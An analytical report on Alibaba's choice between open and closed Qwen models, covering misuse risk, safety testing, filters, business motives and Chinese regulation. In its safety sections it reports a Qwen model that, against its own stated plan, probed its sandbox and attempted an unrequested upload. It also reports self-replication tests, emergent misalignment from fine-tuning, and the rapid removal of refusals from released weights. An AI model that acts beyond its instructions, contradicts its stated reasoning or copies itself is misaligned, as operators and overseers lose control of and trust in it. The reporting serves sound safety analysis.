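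A closed model still affects misuse risk, because an attacker who needs only one good answer may get it with a jailbreak before anyone notices. Defenders can also use closed models to see what open ones will probably be able to do within a year. AISI does this, but warns that the next gap between closed and open models may differ. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and open models might take longer to match them.

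### What general scores leave out

These lags are all measured with tests that developers can prepare for. A company may train a model on problems much like those in a well-known test, which raises its score more than its ability to solve new problems. If Alibaba did this more for its open models than for Max, the true lags would be longer. New tests help reveal such training, but a model's rank can also fall because better rivals have come out, as with the September update.

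A score also depends on how much work the model does. On GDPval-AA, a test of office tasks, Qwen3.8-Max took 64 steps per task, compared with 14 for Qwen3.7-Max, and read 15 times as much input, according to The Decoder. Some of its improvement may come from taking more steps, and Qwen3.7-Max might have scored higher if its users had made it do the same. The 11-point gap would then overstate how much better the newer model is. If Qwen3.7-Max was in fact the stronger of the two, the lag would be longer than 84 days.

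Average scores can also hide changes in the skills that matter for safety. Qwen3.8-Max had the best result of any model on a test of simulated requests from bank customers, a skill that is commercially valuable to Alibaba but of little use to a hacker. Skills like this could raise a model's average by several points without making it more dangerous, while a large improvement in one kind of attack could barely change the average. The release lag for general ability may therefore be very different from the lag for hacking or biology.

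In AISI's tests, how far an open model trailed closed ones depended on the task. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and a simulated attack on a company network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the open DeepSeek V4-Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. On the long attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best hacking models even when it came out. AISI gives the long attack less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind.

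On the other hand, each attempt with an open model can be cheap. AISI estimates that one long run cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with the weaker model for the price of one with the stronger, but the extra attempts would not help if the model got stuck at the same step every time.

Alibaba trained its smaller Qwen3 models on the output of larger ones, a method called distillation. This took only a tenth of the computing time of its full four-stage method, so the company has good reason to keep using it. But a small model trained this way may match its teacher's answers on familiar questions and still fail on long or unusual tasks. If that happened with Qwen3.8-27B, it replaced Qwen3.7-Max less completely than its score of 52 suggests.

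Alibaba also releases some of a Max model's abilities if it trains an open model on that model's output (distillation), even though the Max model's weights stay closed. To withhold a dangerous skill, a company would also have to remove it from the training examples or test the open model for it before release.

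## What safety testing was done, and what it found

Alibaba publishes dozens of test scores with its open models, and most of them show customers how useful a model is. To judge which models are safe to release, it would need different tests that measure how much a model helps someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it ever acts against its operator's instructions.

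### What Alibaba published with its open models

Alibaba published a safety test in its July 2024 technical report on Qwen2. The Qwen team gave the 72B model requests involving illegal acts, fraud, pornography and invasions of privacy, and counted the harmful answers. The model answered harmfully about 2% of the time for fraud and 23% for pornography, slightly less often than OpenAI's GPT-4 in each case. This kind of test measures how often a model refuses, but not what it could do for somebody who got past its refusals.

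The Qwen2.5 technical report, from five months later, has no such test. The team trained a second model, called a reward model, to score answers during training and to score harmless ones higher. They reported how well the reward model did this, but not how often the models Alibaba released gave harmful answers. The report also has no results on biological, chemical or hacking misuse, or on loss of control.

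The Qwen3 technical report has no results in those areas either. It says the team labelled more than 30 trillion tokens of training text by subject, educational value, safety and other attributes to choose what to train on. It doesn't explain what the team counted as unsafe or how much text they left out. One group of tests is titled "alignment", a term safety researchers use for making a model act as people intend, but these tests measure how well Qwen3 follows instructions and writes.

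Missing details about the training data matter because keeping dangerous material out of that data is the protection most likely to remain effective after a model is released. The *Alibaba Transparency Report*, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, names the Qwen3 report as the most relevant document on how Alibaba acquired its data, but scores the company 0 on that question.

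Alibaba published even less about Qwen3.8-Max at first. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* noted that there was no technical report or model card yet, and listed the training data and methods as undisclosed. Alibaba later released a model card with the weights, but few of the card's 31 tests measure attack skills well. To find out how dangerous the model's command-line skills are, testers would need to have it attack practice systems with security flaws and see how far it got.

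Alibaba may have run these tests privately. Good results would have helped it answer critics of open weights, so its silence is weak evidence that it didn't run the tests or didn't like the results. A developer may also keep such results private to avoid showing attackers what a model does well.

### Filters and refusals

In September 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a set of open-weight models that check text for harmful content. They come in three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and cover 119 languages and dialects. One version reads a whole request or answer and labels it safe, controversial or unsafe. The other checks an answer token by token as the main model writes it, so a service can cut the answer off partway. The "controversial" label lets each operator decide how strict to be.

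Qwen3Guard's categories include violence, which covers making weapons, and non-violent crime, which covers hacking and producing drugs. Others cover sexual content, self-harm, personal data, copyright and politically sensitive topics. The list would suit a company that runs a public chatbot. It has no separate category for biological or chemical weapons, though a request for help with such weapons should count as violence.

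Qwen3Guard works as a filter only if a service's operator writes a program that sends it each message and blocks those it labels unsafe. An attacker who downloads the main model can run it without that program. Attackers can also download Qwen3Guard and rephrase a request until it passes, which could help them get past services that rely on it.

A refusal, by contrast, comes from the main model, so everyone who downloads the model gets it. But users can and do remove it quickly. According to Engenious, a technology company, Alibaba published Qwen3.8-27B with its safety training in place on 14 August 2026. An independent user uploaded a version with the refusals removed the next day, and a version in a format for home computers followed a day later. People can therefore download a Qwen model that never refuses without knowing how to make one.

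People who fine-tune a model on poor data can also damage its safety training by accident. In 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on bad advice in a narrow area, for example medicine. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as expressing a wish to control people, to up to 40% of unrelated questions.

Neither the Qwen2.5 nor the Qwen3 technical report includes a test of what the models can do once an attacker has removed their refusals, though Tse and colleagues recommend this kind of test for open-weight models.

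### Alibaba's commitments and its grades

Alibaba describes its safety process on its *Model Governance* web page. The page lists six principles, including "Safety and Reliability" and "Trustworthiness and Controllability", and divides a model's development into phases, one of which is safety evaluation. It also has a section on prohibited uses of Qwen. The principles are too general to determine whether a particular model is safe to publish. Someone could cite "Open Co-Governance", another of the six, in favour of releasing a model and "Safety and Reliability" against it.

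A capability threshold would be more specific. For example, a company might promise to withhold any model that lets an untrained person carry out most steps of making a known virus. Alibaba doesn't appear to have published a threshold of this kind for any type of harm. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies in 2025, and Alibaba was not among them.

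In December 2024, Alibaba and 16 other companies, including its Chinese competitors, signed a less specific set of safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a government-backed Chinese industry body. They promised to set up risk-management teams, test their models for safety (including by simulated attack), protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their safety practices, and support research on frontier risks.

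These promises don't set a level of risk at which a company must stop, so a company could keep all of them and still publish any model it liked. Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which governments and companies announced in Seoul in May 2024, signatories promised to define an intolerable level of risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. The original signatories included Z.AI, then called Zhipu, but not Alibaba.

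The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, gave Alibaba Cloud a D− in its December 2025 AI Safety Index. That was the lowest grade among the eight companies it assessed, though the highest, given to Anthropic and OpenAI, was only a C+. The grade is better evidence of how much Alibaba discloses than of how dangerous its models are, because reviewers have to rely heavily on what companies disclose. A company that tests carefully but publishes little would also do badly.

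Without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell whether a Max model that Alibaba keeps closed crossed a limit. They also can't tell whether one that it releases openly had to pass a test.

### What Alibaba changed in Qwen4-Max

Alibaba was more explicit about safety when it launched Qwen4-Max. Souissi (2026), in *Alibaba lance Qwen4-Max, son nouveau modèle d’IA axé sur la performance*, reports that the company removed data on cyberattacks but kept data on finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Alibaba also trained the model against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, as Stan describes, and added controls during training to reduce code injection, memory errors and faulty access controls, which are common software flaws.

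The controls on software flaws mainly protect customers who use Qwen4-Max to write programs, since insecure code would expose them to attack. The removal of attack data and the training against weapons misuse protect the public from customers who might misuse the model.

If Alibaba published the weights, the removal of attack data would probably be harder to undo than the training against weapons misuse, because an attacker would have to collect similar data and retrain a model with 2.4 trillion parameters.

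Removing attack data may achieve less than it seems to, because a model has to find a vulnerability before it can either fix or exploit it. Alibaba kept the data that teaches the model to find vulnerabilities, and also greatly improved its general programming. Souissi notes that independent evaluations have yet to confirm that the measures work. A good test would compare Qwen4-Max with Qwen3.8-Max on the same practice attacks. If Qwen4-Max did better despite the missing data, its improved programming would have outweighed the effect of removing that data.

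None of this coverage reports that Alibaba gave safety as its reason for keeping the weights closed. ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta Qwen4-Max, un modelo de IA que prioriza la ciberdefensa* (2026) mentions the closed weights and the removed data in the same sentence, which might suggest to readers that one led to the other. According to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, the launch announcement ended with a promise to release smaller open models trained with the same generation of methods. If those methods include the new safety measures, Alibaba meant the measures for both open and closed models.

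The clearest safety statement may have come with a closed model because Alibaba was trying to sell it. Souissi lists finance, health and law among the target markets and describes safety, along with performance and cost, as a way for Alibaba to stand out from its competitors. A bank or hospital will ask about safety before signing a contract, but someone who downloads free model weights has no contract with Alibaba and can do their own checks. Alibaba may also expect more of the blame if an attacker uses a model on Alibaba's servers than if they use a downloaded one.

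The criticism that followed Cohere's report on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is another possible reason, but Alibaba had probably removed the data by then. Cohere published the report on 26 October 2026, only 16 days before Alibaba began previewing Qwen4-Max, which left very little time to remove data and retrain such a large model. The criticism may still have persuaded Alibaba to say more about safety at the launch.

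### What outside testers found

In 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University tested an open Qwen model for loss of control. They connected Qwen2.5-72B to software that let it run commands on a computer holding its own weights, and told it to copy itself. A trial succeeded if a separate working copy was running at the end. The Qwen model succeeded in 90% of trials and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in 50%. Pan and colleagues called self-copying a "red line" that AI systems had crossed.

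The test shows that an open Qwen model had one of the skills an AI system would need to escape human control. The finding is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers told the models to copy themselves, and anyone with the files can copy them by hand. The models also didn't have to break into another machine or hide from anybody. Alibaba published the larger Qwen3-235B-A22B about four months later, so the result doesn't seem to have stopped it from releasing such models.

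Two government institutes, the American CAISI and the British AISI, have tested other Chinese models for hacking ability, but neither seems to have published an assessment of any Qwen3.8 model. The nearest comparison is their joint preliminary assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, summarises it as rating the offensive cyber abilities of recent top Chinese models as significantly behind.

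The K3 assessment is only a rough guide to Qwen3.8-Max. The two models have similar general scores, but models with similar scores can still differ a good deal at hacking, and Alibaba trained Qwen3.8-Max for the kind of long programming tasks that hacking resembles. The assessment also covers only hacking, so it provides no evidence on whether Qwen3.8-Max would help someone make a biological weapon.

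CAISI or AISI could still test Qwen3.8-Max without asking Alibaba, because the weights are public. They could remove the refusals and fine-tune the model on attack data to find out the most an attacker could get from it. Unless Alibaba gave them special access, they would have to test Qwen4-Max through the API, where a refusal could hide an ability. Outsiders therefore can't easily check whether removing the attack data worked on Qwen4-Max, the only model for which Alibaba has announced that step.

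### The upload that Cohere reported

Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* examines a different risk, that a model will do something its user never asked for. Cohere says it ran Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a model can't affect other systems. According to The Next Web's *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (2026), the test was a Microsoft benchmark for AI agents that do a security analyst's job. The model had to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads.

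Instead, the model explored the machine, checked which file-transfer tools it had, and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing. Just before this, it had written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. The sandbox blocked the upload. When Cohere ran the same task again, the model wrote a correct rule.

Cohere saw this behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 of the model's calls. It calculated that there could still be up to 100 such attempts a week on a service handling 10 million agent steps a week. The low rate means Alibaba could easily have missed the problem in its own testing. If the rate were one in 100,000, a developer who ran 10,000 test calls would have about a 10% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, and would need about 300,000 calls for a 95% chance.

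Cohere then tried to find out what triggered the behaviour. It gave the model the start of a command the model had written earlier and collected hundreds of continuations. In 23% to 36% of them, the model used an address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. When Cohere added an instruction to save a download, the share of continuations with a web address rose from 4% to 92%. The share that pointed to hosts on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%, and the most common of these hosts was an Alibaba service.

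These follow-up figures don't show how often the model would do this unprompted. KIberblick, a German AI news site, collected the main objections. Cohere had published the record of only one incident. Its follow-up script began just before the point where the model would write an address, so the script itself may have steered the model towards the network. The 64 addresses the model produced included Amazon and Microsoft hosts as well as placeholders. Nobody had run other models, such as DeepSeek or Llama, through the same test. The storage address in Beijing didn't exist when the news site VentureBeat looked for it, though it might have existed earlier.

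Cohere could not determine whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. Researchers whom TechCrunch consulted considered a training leftover more likely, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026). Alibaba may have trained the model in sandboxes connected to its own cloud, where uploading a test file was a normal step, and the model may occasionally repeat that step. *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) reports that the security company Check Point found in a follow-up on 29 October that the upload destinations varied. That counts somewhat against a secret channel to one server in Beijing.

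Cohere also had a commercial interest in the story. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) points out that Cohere competes with Qwen by selling models to governments and businesses as "sovereign AI". In the same post, Cohere called on governments to set requirements for where models come from, which would help it and hurt Alibaba. This is a reason to want independent replication, but it doesn't make the attempted upload less real, and Cohere published material that others could check.

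The news broke outside business hours, and Alibaba was not immediately available for comment. According to KIberblick, Alibaba had made no statement by 27 October and had not answered questions from VentureBeat and The Register. If the cause was something left over from training, Alibaba could probably have confirmed it by checking how it had trained the model.

Limiting the model's capabilities would not have prevented this incident, since uploading a test string takes little skill. Only testing the model's behavior across a very large number of tasks could have caught the fault before release. KIberblick reports that people had downloaded Qwen3.8-Flash-Next more than three million times by late October, and each operator would have to block the uploads separately.

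## Alibaba's stated reasons and its business results

On 20 August 2026, eight days after the company published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave investors a commercial reason for open models. Speaking through an interpreter, he said that "a thriving open-source model ecosystem drives greater demand for our cloud computing services", according to Statementdog's transcript, *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. Alibaba expects some users of its free models to become paying cloud customers.

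Wu's statement on the earnings call is good evidence that Alibaba has a commercial motive for opening models, but it doesn't help much in judging whether safety concerns also limit what the company releases. Investors listen to these calls to hear about profit, so a chief executive would have little reason to mention safety reviews even if the company had carried them out.

### What Alibaba has said about opening models

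Alibaba's earlier explanations were also about customers. On its call for the June quarter of 2024, the company said that open models give developers more control and more room to optimise, according to the summary in Statementdog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2025 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. Statementdog's summary of the call a year later, in *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*, adds that open models were attracting users overseas and helping customers build their own applications.

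According to China Daily's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025), Zhou Jingren, the chief technology officer of Alibaba's cloud business, said in July 2025 that the company was ready to help developers and businesses of all sizes and to encourage the open-source community to grow. In the same article, Ye Jieping, a vice-president of Alibaba Cloud, said that Qwen had achieved "full-scale" open-sourcing. Ye probably meant that the open models came in every size. But the weights of Qwen2.5-Max, which had been on sale for six months by then, were still closed.

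These reasons explain why Alibaba opens models, but not why it usually keeps Max closed. A bank that wants control over a small model would presumably want control over the largest one too, and so would an overseas company reluctant to send its data to a Chinese server.

The section on models in Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) also gives no reason for releasing Qwen3.8-Max's weights. It mentions the release in the same sentence as the model's launch.

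Wu's emphasis had changed by the next earnings call, on 19 November, three days after Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max with closed weights. In August, Wu's prepared remarks included the number of Qwen model downloads. In November, according to 中财网's *阿里巴巴电话会：正使用自研芯片训练下一代新模型，AI产品年化收入已超过100亿美元* (2026), Wu used the opening remarks to praise Qwen4-Max's programming and its ability to carry out tasks, spent much longer on Alibaba's own AI chips, and didn't mention open models. Alibaba may simply have had no new open flagship to announce.

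### How a free model leads to a cloud bill

The business that Wu described in August works roughly like this:

1. A developer downloads a small Qwen model and tries it out. Alibaba earns nothing at this stage, though it may gain a visitor to ModelScope, its own site for sharing models, which had 16 million users by June 2025.
2. The developer adapts the model and builds a product on it. The team writes its prompts and tests for Qwen, so changing to another family of models would take some work.
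3. The product attracts users and outgrows the developer's own machines. The developer then rents AI chips, or pays a cloud company for each token the model processes, and usually needs storage, databases and networking as well.
4. Some tasks turn out to be too hard for the small model, and the developer pays to send those to Max.

Alibaba can lose the customer at the third step, because other cloud companies can run the same open model. It still has a good chance of winning the customer in China, where the research firm Omdia put its share of the AI cloud market in 2025 at 38.1%, the largest. At the fourth step, the customer has to come to Alibaba as long as Max is closed.

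Wu said in August that people had downloaded Qwen models more than 3 billion times and built over 300,000 other models on them. The download figure greatly overstates the number of users, since automated systems may download the same files repeatedly.

Counts of models derived from Qwen don't agree. Alibaba reported more than 180,000 on Hugging Face alone by 31 October 2025, over twice as many as for the second-placed family, according to 环球网's *阿里财报:四个季度资本开支1200亿,全栈AI能力全面提升* (2025). Xu and colleagues cite a Hugging Face count of only "more than 150,000" for August 2026. Wu may have included other sites, or models built on models that were themselves built on Qwen. Qwen is very widely used by any of these counts, but the counts don't show how many paying customers began with a free download.

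### How much Alibaba earns from AI

Alibaba earned 17.918 billion yuan from AI products in the September quarter of 2026, according to *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (程, 2026). That is about $2.67 billion at the exchange rate in *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (Global Times, 2026), or $10.7 billion a year at that pace. The figure rose 45% from the June quarter and at least doubled from a year earlier for the thirteenth quarter in a row.

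AI's share of Alibaba Cloud's revenue from outside customers has also grown substantially. It was just over 20% in the September quarter of 2025, according to Statementdog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, and 30% in the March quarter of 2026, as Alibaba (2026) announced. It was 35% in the June quarter. Wu gave 49% for the September quarter, but as a share of recurring revenue, which excludes sales of computing equipment, so part of the last increase may come from the change in definition.

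Most of this money doesn't come from selling access to models. Wu said in August that Alibaba's model and application services were bringing in more than 16 billion yuan a year (about $2.4 billion). AI products as a whole were bringing in 49.5 billion, and most of the difference presumably came from customers who rented chips to train and run models themselves. So access to all the Qwen models made up at most about a third of Alibaba's AI revenue, and access to Max accounted for only part of that.

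Publishing a Max model would therefore put a fairly small share of Alibaba's AI revenue directly at risk. The indirect loss could be larger, since a customer who comes for Max may also buy storage and computing. Alibaba also expected fast growth, with a target of 30 billion yuan a year from model services by the end of 2026.

### What other clouds could do with Max

A cloud company that downloaded the weights of a Max model would have to pay for chips and electricity but not for training. Suppose a programming job on Qwen4-Max uses 2 million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens. At Alibaba's prices of $1.50 and $4.50 per million tokens, the job costs the customer $3.45. If running the job costs $2.00 (an invented figure), Alibaba has $1.45 left towards the cost of developing the model. A rival with the same weights could charge $2.50 and still make a profit.

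Alibaba itself sells access to other developers' models. Wu said that Alibaba's latest chips were already serving Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max to outside customers. Another speaker on the August call, unnamed in the transcript, said that Alibaba made about the same gross margin from hosting other companies' models as from hosting its own. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service, which normally exclude the cost of developing the model. Rival clouds could presumably earn similar margins from hosting Qwen.

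The similar margins also mean that Alibaba loses little if a customer on its platform chooses K3 over Qwen. It loses much more if the customer moves to another cloud, and a closed Max gives customers a reason to stay.

Suppose customers spend 100 yuan on a closed Max model, all of which goes to Alibaba. If Alibaba published the weights and customers then divided their spending among clouds according to Omdia's market shares, Alibaba would receive 38 yuan. Total spending on the model would have to rise to about 2.6 times its current level for Alibaba to earn as much as before. In practice, Alibaba's share might be higher, because some customers would trust the developer to run its own model best. Outside China, where most customers already use other clouds, it would probably be lower.

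Releasing a small model, unlike a large one, puts few of Alibaba's sales at risk, because Alibaba charges very little for small models and many of their users would run them at home or choose a rival's free model. This gives Alibaba a commercial reason to divide open models from closed ones by size, regardless of how dangerous it judges them to be.

### Wu's remark about applications

An argument Wu made on 19 November would give Alibaba another reason to withhold its best models. Discussing whether models or applications would matter more, Wu said that an application without a distinctive and stronger model of its own may struggle to keep its users. If many applications run on the same model, customers can easily switch between them (陈, 2026, *阿里巴巴吴泳铭：倘若多个应用底层都使用相同模型，应用本身可替代性非常高*).

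陈's short paraphrase of the remark doesn't mention open weights, but the argument extends easily to them. Alibaba sells QwenWork, an AI assistant for office work, and is trying to make the Qwen app a personal assistant for shopping and travel. If it published the weights of the model behind QwenWork, a competitor could build a similar assistant on the same model, and by Wu's reasoning customers would have little reason to prefer Alibaba's. The Qwen3.8-Max licence already restricted such assistants.

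The problem with this extension is that Alibaba sells access to Qwen4-Max through its API, so a competitor can already build an office assistant on the same model by paying for it. Taken strictly, Wu's argument would count against selling the model to other application makers at all. But by selling access, Alibaba still earns money whenever the competitor's customers use the assistant, sets the price, and can keep new features for its own products.

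The unnamed speaker in August expressed a similar personal opinion about future revenue, calling API sales a "short-term transitional approach". The speaker said that once companies get close to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), they would earn far more by delivering finished products and research than by charging for tokens.

If Alibaba acts on that view, its commercial reason to keep its best model to itself will grow as the model improves, just as a safety reason would. For now, the view makes it easier to give a model away, because it implies that API revenue is temporary. The speaker also said that "there are different views even inside our own company" about how models will make money, so Alibaba may not have had a settled policy behind its August and November decisions.

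### The 2026 reorganisation

Lin Junyang, who had led the technical work on Qwen, left Alibaba in March 2026. Around the end of that month, Alibaba set up a unit called Alibaba Token Hub and began focusing on selling tokens, according to *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI* (王, 2026). In early April it stopped publishing the weights of its Plus models, and that spring it also began charging for Qwen Code, its programming tool.

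Alibaba was already separating open Qwen models from a closed Max before the reorganisation, and kept both Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed while Lin was still there. The new unit had an obvious interest in charging for the Plus tier, and the dates fit a change of policy under the new management, but that management did not close Qwen altogether. In April, Alibaba promised to go on opening smaller models, and it did so within two weeks. In August, about five months after Lin left, it published the largest model it had ever opened.

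During the June quarter Alibaba also rearranged its accounts. It put its cloud business together with T-Head, its chip designer, and put the laboratories that develop Qwen together with the Qwen app and QwenWork. The results, in billions of yuan, show how differently the two groups perform:

| | June quarter 2026 | September quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Cloud and Compute Services, revenue | 48.4 | 61.0 |
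| AI Cloud and Compute Services, adjusted profit | 5.6 | About 8.8 |
| AI Labs and Applications, revenue | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| AI Labs and Applications, adjusted loss | 13.9 | 10.5 |

The September profit for the cloud group is a calculation from its margin of 14.5%.

The group that develops Qwen loses a great deal of money while the group that sells computing makes a profit, partly because of how Alibaba's accounts divide the business. The Qwen group pays to train the models and to run and advertise the Qwen app. The cloud group's results include the computing used to answer customers' requests, so it benefits when a better model brings in more requests.

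Losses on this scale give Alibaba a strong reason to charge for its best models. In the June quarter, the laboratories and applications lost nearly as much as model and application services were bringing in over a whole year. But the losses don't explain the order of events. Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max in August, just after the worse of the two quarters, and kept Qwen4-Max closed in November, when the loss had shrunk. If money had been the main consideration, it would have made more sense to keep the first model closed and open the second.

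### Why Alibaba gave away its largest model

Alibaba's release of Qwen3.8-Max is the hardest to explain if the company withholds models to protect its revenue. Qwen3.8-Max was its most capable model, and Alibaba gave it away just after launching it, when customers should have been most willing to pay for it.

One reply is that very few users can afford to run a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. Most people who wanted to use it would still have to pay somebody with the right machines, and Alibaba had just started selling a suitable one. Wu said its new "supernode", a group of closely linked AI chips, could efficiently run models with more than 2 trillion parameters. Publishing a model of that size gave customers a reason to rent a supernode.

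The model's size explains why Alibaba would lose few customers to running it on their own computers. Other large clouds can afford the machines, so Alibaba relied on the licence to avoid losing customers to them. The licence sets a $50 million revenue limit for businesses that resell the model, and most companies big enough to host Qwen3.8-Max on a large scale would be over it. Together, the model's size and the licence protected much of the revenue that a closed release would have.

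Alibaba was also short of computing capacity. The company said in August that demand would continue to exceed supply, and that AI chips it had bought in 2018 were still running at full capacity. When a cloud company's machines are full, it loses little if a customer goes elsewhere, because another customer will use the capacity, but it also gains little in the short run from the extra demand that open models are supposed to create.

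So the shortage reduces both what Alibaba loses and what it gains by opening a model. Other considerations could then decide the matter, such as Alibaba's standing among developers after Moonshot released Kimi K3. On the August call, a JPMorgan analyst asked whether releasing Qwen3.8-Max's weights meant that Alibaba expected to make its money from computing rather than models. The unnamed speaker replied that most of the value would be in chips and cloud infrastructure in the short term, but didn't say whether that was why Alibaba had opened the model.

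If Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max to sell computing, it should have wanted to open Qwen4-Max as well, because nearly all of this account was still true in November. Computing was still scarce, Alibaba was selling more supernodes than before, and Qwen4-Max was at least as large as the model it replaced. Alibaba could have published it under the same licence.

Alibaba's expectations about capacity may have changed. According to 王, Wu lowered the forecast for cloud growth in the next financial year from 50% to between 30% and 45% on the November call, and said the company might reduce its long-term target for data centres. If Alibaba can't add machines as quickly as it had hoped, it has to earn more from each one. A model that only Alibaba offers helps, because customers can't compare its price with another supplier's. In August the company had already said that its own leading models gave it "strong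 pricing power" for its computing.

This would explain the change, but it is an inference from the timing. Alibaba also charged a quarter less per token for Qwen4-Max than for Qwen3.8-Max, which suggests it wasn't using its full pricing power. But the new model is cheaper to run, so Alibaba may be making more profit on each token despite the lower price.

Alibaba's plans for its own chips should provide a better test of whether it withholds Max models to protect revenue or to prevent misuse. Wu said that designing chips and models together would lower the company's computing costs, according to TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026). Alibaba expects to start mass-producing its next chip, which has three times the computing power of the current one, in the first quarter of 2027, and to offer large clusters of them in the second. If it can then run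 Qwen more cheaply than any other cloud provider, rivals will find it harder to undercut Alibaba with its own model, and it will lose fewer sales by publishing a Max model's weights. Alibaba would then have more reason to publish them if it had been withholding them only to protect revenue. If it had been withholding them because of what attackers could do with the model, cheaper chips should make no difference, because they would not make the model any safer to release.

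## Chinese government rules and pressure

China has regulated public chatbots since 2023, and in 2026 its officials began discussing limits on foreign access to the country's best AI models. Either the regulations or the talks could explain why Alibaba keeps Qwen-Max closed, but only if they made publishing its weights harder than selling access to it.

### What the 2023 rules require

The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. The measures cover companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through an API. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with regulators. In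 practice, regulators have treated this filing as a request for approval, and companies open a chatbot to everyone only after regulators accept the filing.

The assessment mostly concerns the answers a service gives. TC260-003, a technical standard from February 2024, calls for companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including political subversion, discrimination and privacy violations. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes China's AI rules as strict but focused on protecting the Communist Party's control of information. A model could pass the assessment and still be very good at breaking into computer networks.

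Publishing weights does not seem to trigger these duties by itself. The measures exempt companies and research institutions that develop generative AI without offering a service to the public in China. If a Chinese start-up builds a public chatbot on a downloaded Qwen model, the start-up has to file the chatbot, but Alibaba doesn't have to file anything merely for offering the download.

Qwen-7B looks like an early example. Alibaba published its weights on 3 August 2023, while its own chatbot was still waiting for the clearance it received in September. But the measures took effect 12 days later, so the release doesn't show how regulators would have applied them. The many Qwen models that Alibaba published over the next three years are better evidence that the filing rules don't prevent the release of open weights.

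The filing rules also can't explain why Max is closed. Alibaba offers Max to the Chinese public through its chat service, so it has to satisfy regulators anyway. A company that wanted to avoid filing would do better to publish the weights and offer no service.

### The talks in the summer of 2026

Private pressure is a more plausible explanation, and there is some evidence for it. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) carries a Reuters report from early July. According to three unnamed people who knew about the discussions, the Ministry of Commerce had led meetings over the previous month with technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and Z.AI, about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Officials from the state planning agency also attended.

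Two of the sources said the participants discussed limits on both closed models and more open ones. One said officials talked about making it an offence under China's national security law to steal or leak AI technology, and raised the possibility of restricting who may fund AI start-ups. The scope was still undecided, and any limits might apply only to future models. The two government bodies and the three companies did not respond to Reuters.

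Two of the sources said the officials feared, among other things, that Anthropic's Mythos model could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against China. In June the American government had itself ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its Fable and Mythos models, though it later lifted the controls on Fable.

Some commentators have made the talks sound more definite than Reuters did. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, says the options under discussion go as far as a bar on public release, but Reuters attributes that idea to a separate meeting of Chinese legal experts in May, which an official journal of the Supreme People's Court summarised. The experts proposed three tiers: developers of basic open-source tools would make a simple filing, more advanced technology would go through a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay unpublished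 or within China. Cheung and Wang (2026) argue in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that the government is converging on this approach.

A tiered system would produce much the same pattern as Alibaba's own releases, with small models open and the largest closed. But Alibaba had followed that pattern since January 2025, well before the experts met.

About a month after Reuters reported the talks, Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the largest model it had opened. It is unlikely to have done this if the ministry had told it to keep its best models in China. The officials may have been thinking only of later models, or may not have decided anything yet.

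The talks might even have encouraged Alibaba to open the model. A company that expects limits on future models has a reason to publish its current one before they arrive, so government pressure doesn't necessarily lead to fewer open models in the short run. There is no direct evidence that Alibaba reasoned this way, and competition with Moonshot explains the timing at least as well.

### Xi's speech

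The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July. The next day, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called on the audience at the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Many newspapers took this as an endorsement of open-weight models.

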